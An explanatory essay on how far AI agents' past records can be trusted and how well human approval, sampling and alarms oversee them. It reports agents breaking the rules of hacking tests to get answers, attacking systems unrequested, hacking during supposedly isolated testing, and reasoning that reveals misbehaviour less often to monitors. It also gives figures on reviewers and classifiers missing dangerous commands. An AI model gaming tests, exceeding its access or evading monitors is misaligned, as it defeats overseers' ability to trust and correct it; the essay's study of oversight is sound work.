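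These incidents weakened confidence in records from isolated tests, partly because the isolation proved unreliable. They also showed that testers can miss what an agent has done, so the reliability of a report of no incidents depends on how well the testers searched. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that two testing organisations announced further cases in early August, all from July.

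Even a perfectly sealed test would have the same weakness as any record made under tight controls, which is that the agent never had the chance to do harm. If the shop let its agent work only on a copy of the site for a year, it would still have no direct evidence of how the agent treats customers' data when given access.

The rates from these exercises are a poor guide to ordinary work, though, because AISI told its agents to attack simulated networks. That makes attacks on other systems far more likely than they would be during a repair to a product page. The replayed coding tasks are a better guide for the shop. Astra's rate of 0.063% is about one serious flag in 1,600 tasks, so an agent that makes 60 repairs a week would produce one roughly every six months. This estimate is still rough, because OpenAI's staff have unusual jobs and permissions, and OpenAI warns against treating the result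 as a direct measure of safety elsewhere.

The testers have since changed their practice. On its blog, AISI described security changes to its evaluations in October. It had also based its simulation for testing Astra on attacks that models had carried out against real projects. AISI thinks past incidents are a valuable source of tests, but says finding failures no earlier model has shown is still unsolved.

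### How much of a record carries over

A record can still be useful after something changes. A developer usually trains its next model with many of the same methods and much of the same data, so the new model tends to share some of the old one's habits. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives AISI's figures for how often models broke the rules of its hacking tests to get the answer. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. If AISI ran each model about the same number of times, chance alone could explain the differences. Someone who knew the rate for GPT-5.4 could have predicted the next two fairly well, but nobody could have predicted the figures for unrequested attacks this way.

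A record of failures probably stays more useful than a record of successes when the model changes. Once an agent has deleted a home folder, developers know to test for that and users have a reason to keep backups, even if the next model doesn't have the fault. A thousand successes with the old model offer much less protection against a new fault in its replacement.

A company can carry over part of a model's record to the next version by giving old cases less weight than new ones. The shop needed 720 clean cases to stop reviewing one kind of repair, but its supplier replaces the model every eight weeks, after only 480 cases. If each replacement halves the weight of the existing record, the second version starts with the equivalent of 240 cases and reaches 720 just as the supplier replaces it. The third starts with 360 and reaches 720 in six weeks. If each replacement cuts the weight to a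 tenth, the total never rises above about 533, so the shop can never stop reviewing under this standard. Choosing the weight takes judgment, but the shop can base its choice on evidence by giving both versions the same old repairs and measuring how often they differ.

Monitoring after release also makes it less important to predict everything beforehand. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool-using work, including work for outside customers, for signs of misbehaviour. If a new version behaves differently, monitoring should reveal it sooner than complaints would. However, OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning reveals its misbehaviour less often than earlier models' did. A month in which monitoring finds no misbehaviour is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour for Astra than it would have been for Sol.

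People's records don't always transfer to new conditions either. A brilliant programmer may make a poor manager, and an employee who was honest with small sums may steal a large one. Employers still hire people on past performance, then watch them during a probation period. The comparison supports treating a new model the same way. But a model can change far more in the weeks after probation than a person usually does, and many businesses can start using the same flawed model on the same day.

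### What a record has to state

AISI's report on its simulated company network is a good example of a record others can reuse. It states that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, that no security staff were there to respond, and that one important Windows protection was off for technical reasons. It also discloses that a mistake in the network gave the models a better starting position than intended. A company can compare these conditions with its own network and judge how much of the result applies.

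The version tested also matters. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI told reporters that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and that the public version has stricter safeguards. The tests are still evidence of the model's ability, but they do not measure how easily a customer could use the public version for an attack.

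For its product descriptions, the shop's record might look like this, again with invented details.

| The record states | The shop's entry |
|---|---|
| System | The exact model version, the agent software and the dates of the pilot |
| Tasks | 150 repairs, taken in the order they arrived, on pages built from 40 templates |
| Access | A copy of the shop, with no customer data and no internet |
| Instructions | The full text, written by two programmers |
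| Repetition | 20 of the repairs attempted five times each, with different wording |
| Checking | One programmer read everything and caught 17 of 20 errors planted by a colleague |
| Results | Three repairs rejected, with the reasons |
| Blocked attempts | Two attempts to open files outside the shop's folder |
| Signs of evaluation awareness | None in the agent's written reasoning, which may be incomplete |

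When the supplier changes the model, only the first line of this record goes out of date. The company can run the new version on the same 150 repairs overnight, and the programmer only has to read the repairs that differ from those she has already approved. If she finds nothing wrong, she can be fairly sure that the new version is not much worse at descriptions than the old one. But even 150 clean repairs are consistent with a failure rate of 2%, so they cannot show whether the new version will one day delete the whole shop. The company needs backups and a sandbox to protect against that, regardless of the record.

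## Does human checking work while trust is withheld?

Utah's officials kept the Doctronic pilot going because a doctor was still approving every prescription renewal. A programmer who uses a coding agent without trusting it has the same safeguard, because she checks what it does. Both arrangements are safe only if the person checking would notice a mistake, and decades of research suggest that people notice fewer mistakes when a machine is usually right.

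### Why attention falls

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that designers of factory and aircraft systems automate whatever they can because they think human operators are unreliable, then ask the operator to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. But experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are, just as they can probably click "approve" without noticing what they are approving.

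*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found that people become complacent about automation when they have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. A programmer who approves an agent's commands while writing her own code is in this position.

People may also stop checking because it no longer seems worth the effort. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models a recruiter who receives an AI's assessment of each job candidate. She can accept the assessment or make the effort to investigate and find the right answer. She investigates only when she still has enough doubt after seeing the assessment to justify the effort, so the more precise the AI is, the fewer candidates she investigates.

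The table applies his model to an example in which half the candidates are good and investigating costs the decision-maker a tenth of what a right decision is worth to her. She therefore accepts the AI's assessment whenever her chance of being wrong after seeing it is below 10%.

| Accuracy of the AI alone | Candidates she does not investigate | Wrong decisions by the two together |
|---|---|---|
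| 50% (no better than chance) | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 20% | 1.0% |
| 87.5% | 59% | 1.6% |
| 94% | 80% | 1.1% |
| 97% | 90% | 0.7% |

The recruiter and the AI together make more mistakes when the AI is 87.5% accurate than when it is 75% accurate. Above 87.5%, further gains in the AI's accuracy outweigh the loss of checking. The recruiter is behaving sensibly by her own standards, but her employer may lose far more from a bad decision than she does.

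To test the model, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to each assess 44 applications for a software job. He randomly gave each recruiter a perfect AI, a good one, a worse one or none, and told them which kind they had. They had to judge candidates only on mathematical ability, and he could compare their judgments with real test scores.

Recruiters with better AI were less accurate than those with worse AI. The people with worse AI spent longer on each application and were less likely to accept its recommendation automatically. More experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect. They could improve on poor advice, but they did worse than inexperienced recruiters when the AI was very good. Inattention may not fully explain the result, because even an attentive recruiter makes a mistake whenever she overrules a perfect AI.

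### Losing the skill to step in

Someone who notices a failure still has to know what to do about it. Bainbridge pointed out that skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may no longer be good at running it. Taking over requires more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong. The operator also needs to know the current state of the plant. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone responding to a sudden failure doesn't have that time.

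Colonoscopy provides some evidence that doctors lose skill when they work with AI. In an observational study published in 2025, doctors who had become used to AI assistance found precancerous growths less often without it than they had before AI arrived. Other changes, such as a different mix of patients, could explain some of the drop. The assistance does seem to help, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, identifies colonoscopy and breast screening as the areas with the strongest evidence of benefit. But a doctor who has become worse at finding growths alone is probably also worse at noticing the ones the AI misses.

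Bainbridge suggested having operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. The online shop could have its programmer do one repair in ten herself. If the agent would otherwise make 60 repairs a week and each takes her an hour, she would spend about six hours a week on them. This time is easiest to justify while the agent is working well, but that is also when managers are most likely to cut it. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

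The next generation of reviewers may find checking harder. Bainbridge noted that the people monitoring automated plants in her day had once run them manually, and that later operators would not have that experience. Similarly, a programmer who has reviewed code written by AI agents since her first day at work may never have fixed a serious fault herself.

### What a 93% approval rate means

The widely repeated figure that users accept 93% of permission prompts in Claude Code comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, concluded from it that human approval had become a formality. Anthropic blames "approval fatigue", but attentive users of a good agent would also approve nearly everything.

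At the later approval rate of 97%, users reject three of every 100 requests. There may have been only three bad requests if users catch every one. But if they catch one in seven, there could have been 21, of which users approved 18. Few agents are likely to be that bad, but the approval rate alone can't rule it out. Someone has to know which requests were bad to tell attentive users from inattentive ones.

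In the most direct test so far of how well people review an agent's requests, Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Partway through each coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in the session, but about 5% did after 50 or more prompts.

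The automated classifier that Anthropic uses in auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught 6 of the 116 it missed, so adding a human to the classifier would have raised the total only to 89.6%. If the testers had been as good at spotting those 116 as the others, they would have caught about 17, so the commands the classifier missed were apparently also harder for people to recognise.

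Anthropic published these results while promoting the classifier. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, so a programmer working on her company's live database would presumably read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being assessed, which should have made them more careful than usual. Even if real users caught three times as many of these commands, they would still approve more than half.

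Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because people chose their own settings and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

### When output doubles

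Reviewers can also run out of time. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

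The company reached its target after ten months. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44. Total volume grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
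| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

These percentages understate how much more code now goes unread. For every 100 pull requests the company produced before, 11 had no human review. It now produces about 310 in the same time, and about 99 of them have none, nine times as many. The number with a written human comment also rose, from about 39 to 65. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Each person seems to have done about as much careful reviewing as before, while the extra code got quick approvals or went to automated reviewers. Some of the approvals without comment may have been careful too, since a good change may not need one.

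The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. It would probably have risen if thinner review had let through many obvious faults, and He and colleagues take the decline as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

But a low revert rate is weak evidence that the reviews were good. A fault leads to a revert only if someone notices it and decides to undo the change instead of repairing it. A security hole may go unnoticed for a year, and hard-to-maintain code may never be reverted. The rise in bug fixes is slightly worrying. The researchers estimate that by the end of the study, AI use had raised bug fixes per developer to 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They could not tell whether the fixes addressed old faults or new ones, though developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new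 features.

The steady revert rate also doesn't show that human review was unnecessary. Automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or human reviewers may never have caught many of the faults that lead to reverts. The merge rate is even less informative, because the company began approving some changes automatically late in the study.

Other organisations show a milder version of the same trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI involvement. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for most of it. Comments per 1,000 lines of code fell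 by about half for both kinds of pull request.

Reviewers do not seem to neglect AI-written code more than human-written code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it studied received more comments on average than those written by people. He et al. also found slightly more human comments on AI-written changes than on comparable changes by the same author in the same month. The growing volume of code therefore explains thin review better than excessive trust in AI does.

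### Breast screening as a check that worked

The MASAI trial in Sweden is good evidence that people and AI can check effectively together. In one arm, two radiologists read every mammogram, which was the usual practice. In the other, AI software scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the software also supported the radiologists' decisions.

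*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that radiologists using AI in the trial found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual double reading, and that their reading workload fell by 44%. False alarms did not rise significantly. Most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which suggests that the radiologists using AI were finding dangerous cancers early, not just harmless ones.

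The researchers also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between one screening and the next, because finding more cancers at screening does not prove that fewer were missed. The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers. That difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was no worse than the usual method, and it did.

Cancer was rare in this trial, at about six cases in 1,000, so rarity alone doesn't make human checking useless. The radiologists had several advantages over someone approving an agent's commands. They were specialists who examined the image itself and had to make a judgment about every woman instead of waiting for an alarm. The AI directed the second reading to the cases where it was most likely to matter. Later diagnoses also revealed some cancers that screening had missed, so the researchers could measure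 how well the checking worked.

Mammograms in the low-risk group still needed a human reader. In a retrospective study using Norwegian screening data, the software version used in MASAI gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of cancers found at screening, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, but to almost the same share of interval cancers as before. If a hospital no longer had anyone read mammograms that scored below 10, it would rely on the software alone for many of the cancers that are hardest to see.

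The online shop could copy the design by having two programmers read the repairs an AI rates as risky and one read the rest. It should first test whether the risk scores pick out faulty repairs, since success with mammograms is not evidence that such scores work for price changes. The trial also cannot show how much of the benefit came from choosing which mammograms got a second reading and how much came from the software's advice.

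### Do people check chatbots as a matter of routine?

Ordinary users have no trial protocol, but many say they check anyway. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users. About 67% said they double-checked information before acting on it, while only 37% said they generally trusted a chatbot's answers. The correlation between trust and checking was 0.01, so people who trusted chatbots more were about as likely to report checking as those who trusted them less.

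If this is right, people don't start checking a system just because they withhold trust, or stop because they trust it. Checking depended more on the kind of answer. About 68% said they always verified facts, while 37% said the same of creative ideas.

Pyae asked only one question about trust and one about checking, and most respondents were students. When he removed five people who gave the same answer to every question, the correlation was −0.12, so a weak link between trusting more and checking less remains possible. Respondents may also have overstated how much they check.

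Records of real conversations avoid that last problem but miss any checking done elsewhere. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used an AI model to classify users' replies in 489,283 exchanges with chatbots. When the chatbot had made a claim or recommendation that someone could check, users asked for support or disputed it 28.7% of the time. This figure counts asking the chatbot "Are you sure?" as checking, even though the user is only asking the system that may have made the mistake.

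The answers were harder to check than they needed to be. Almost 32% of them cited research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% gave a web address the user could open.

Warning people about AI does not necessarily improve their checking either. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026), 500 people saw either a standard disclaimer or a more detailed explanation of the risks of using AI for health information. The detailed explanations lowered people's trust but did not make them more confident about when to rely on AI. Lower confidence isn't always bad, and the experiment didn't measure whether people caught wrong answers. But a company that only tells its staff not to trust an agent gives them little idea of what to look for.

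### Approvals, samples and alarms

A company can ask people to approve every action, read a random sample, or step in when an alarm goes off. Suppose the shop's agent takes 1,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. The table uses the testers' 13.6% for approvals and assumes that the person reading a sample misses nothing. For alarms, it uses Anthropic's earlier tests of its classifier, which wrongly flagged 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones.

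| Method | Human work | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 1,000 quick decisions | One or two of the ten, before they happen | Most of the rest, especially late in a long session |
| Read a random tenth afterwards | 100 careful reviews | About one of the ten, after it has happened | Nine in ten, though the sample gives a fair estimate of the failure rate |
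| Step in when an alarm sounds | About 12 alarms | About eight of the ten, if the person acts on every real alarm | Dangers that the alarm does not recognise |

Alarms also make the reviewer's job easier. About two in three of the requests she reads are dangerous when she responds to alarms, compared with one in 100 when she has to approve every action, so reading carefully is far more likely to be worth her time. Bainbridge recommended alarms for the same reason. Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions individually but interrupt more often. They may be moving towards this kind of oversight on their own, though they have to notice many of the warning signs themselves.

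The 17% miss rate comes from 52 real cases, so the true rate could be from under 10% to about 30%. It may be higher for dangers that people overlook, because Anthropic collected the cases from actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later. Anthropic says its classifier is no substitute for careful human review of "high-stakes infrastructure".

Bainbridge also asked who would notice if the alarm stopped working. The shop could read a random sample of the actions that raised no alarm, but if two dangerous actions are hidden among 988, a sample of 100 has only about a one-in-five chance of including at least one of them. Planting known errors is a quicker test. Bainbridge warned that deliberately making a computer fail more often would make operators distrust it, so the company should tell reviewers that some of the errors they find will be tests.

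Approval in advance remains the best method for a few actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting a database. If the agent asks about two of these a week, the programmer can read each request properly. Sampling suits harmless and reversible work, such as product descriptions. The shop can also combine these methods by requiring approval for deletions, using alarms for other commands and sampling the finished repairs.

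### When oversight exists only on paper

An approval is a real check only if the person would have refused a bad action. After 50 prompts, Anthropic's testers approved about 95% of the dangerous commands they saw. A company that depends on approvals like these is relying on the system almost unsupervised, even though it records a human decision for every command.

The same is true if the reviewer sees only the agent's summary and the summary leaves out what went wrong, or if she reads the code after a harmful command has already run. She may also lack the time. Someone with 200 changes to approve in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, which may be enough for a spelling correction but not for a new payment system. If her manager expects her to approve everything by the evening, she may be unable to stop a change in practice, even if she has the formal power to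 do so.

By this standard, the company that He and colleagues studied relied on about a third of its pull requests, because no human reviewed them before they were merged, although someone may have tested some of them before they reached customers. Another half were approved without comments, and the records don't show how many of those were read carefully. The doctors in Utah's pilot did more than click to approve, because they asked for more information in 9% of the renewals that the AI recommended, but that figure doesn't show how many unsafe renewals they missed.

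A reviewer's distrust doesn't protect against errors if she approves the work anyway. In the shop's pilot, the programmer caught 17 of the 20 errors that a colleague had planted, so the company had good reason to count her approval as oversight. If she catches only one in 20 a year later, the company is relying on the agent with almost no supervision, even if she still says she doesn't trust it.
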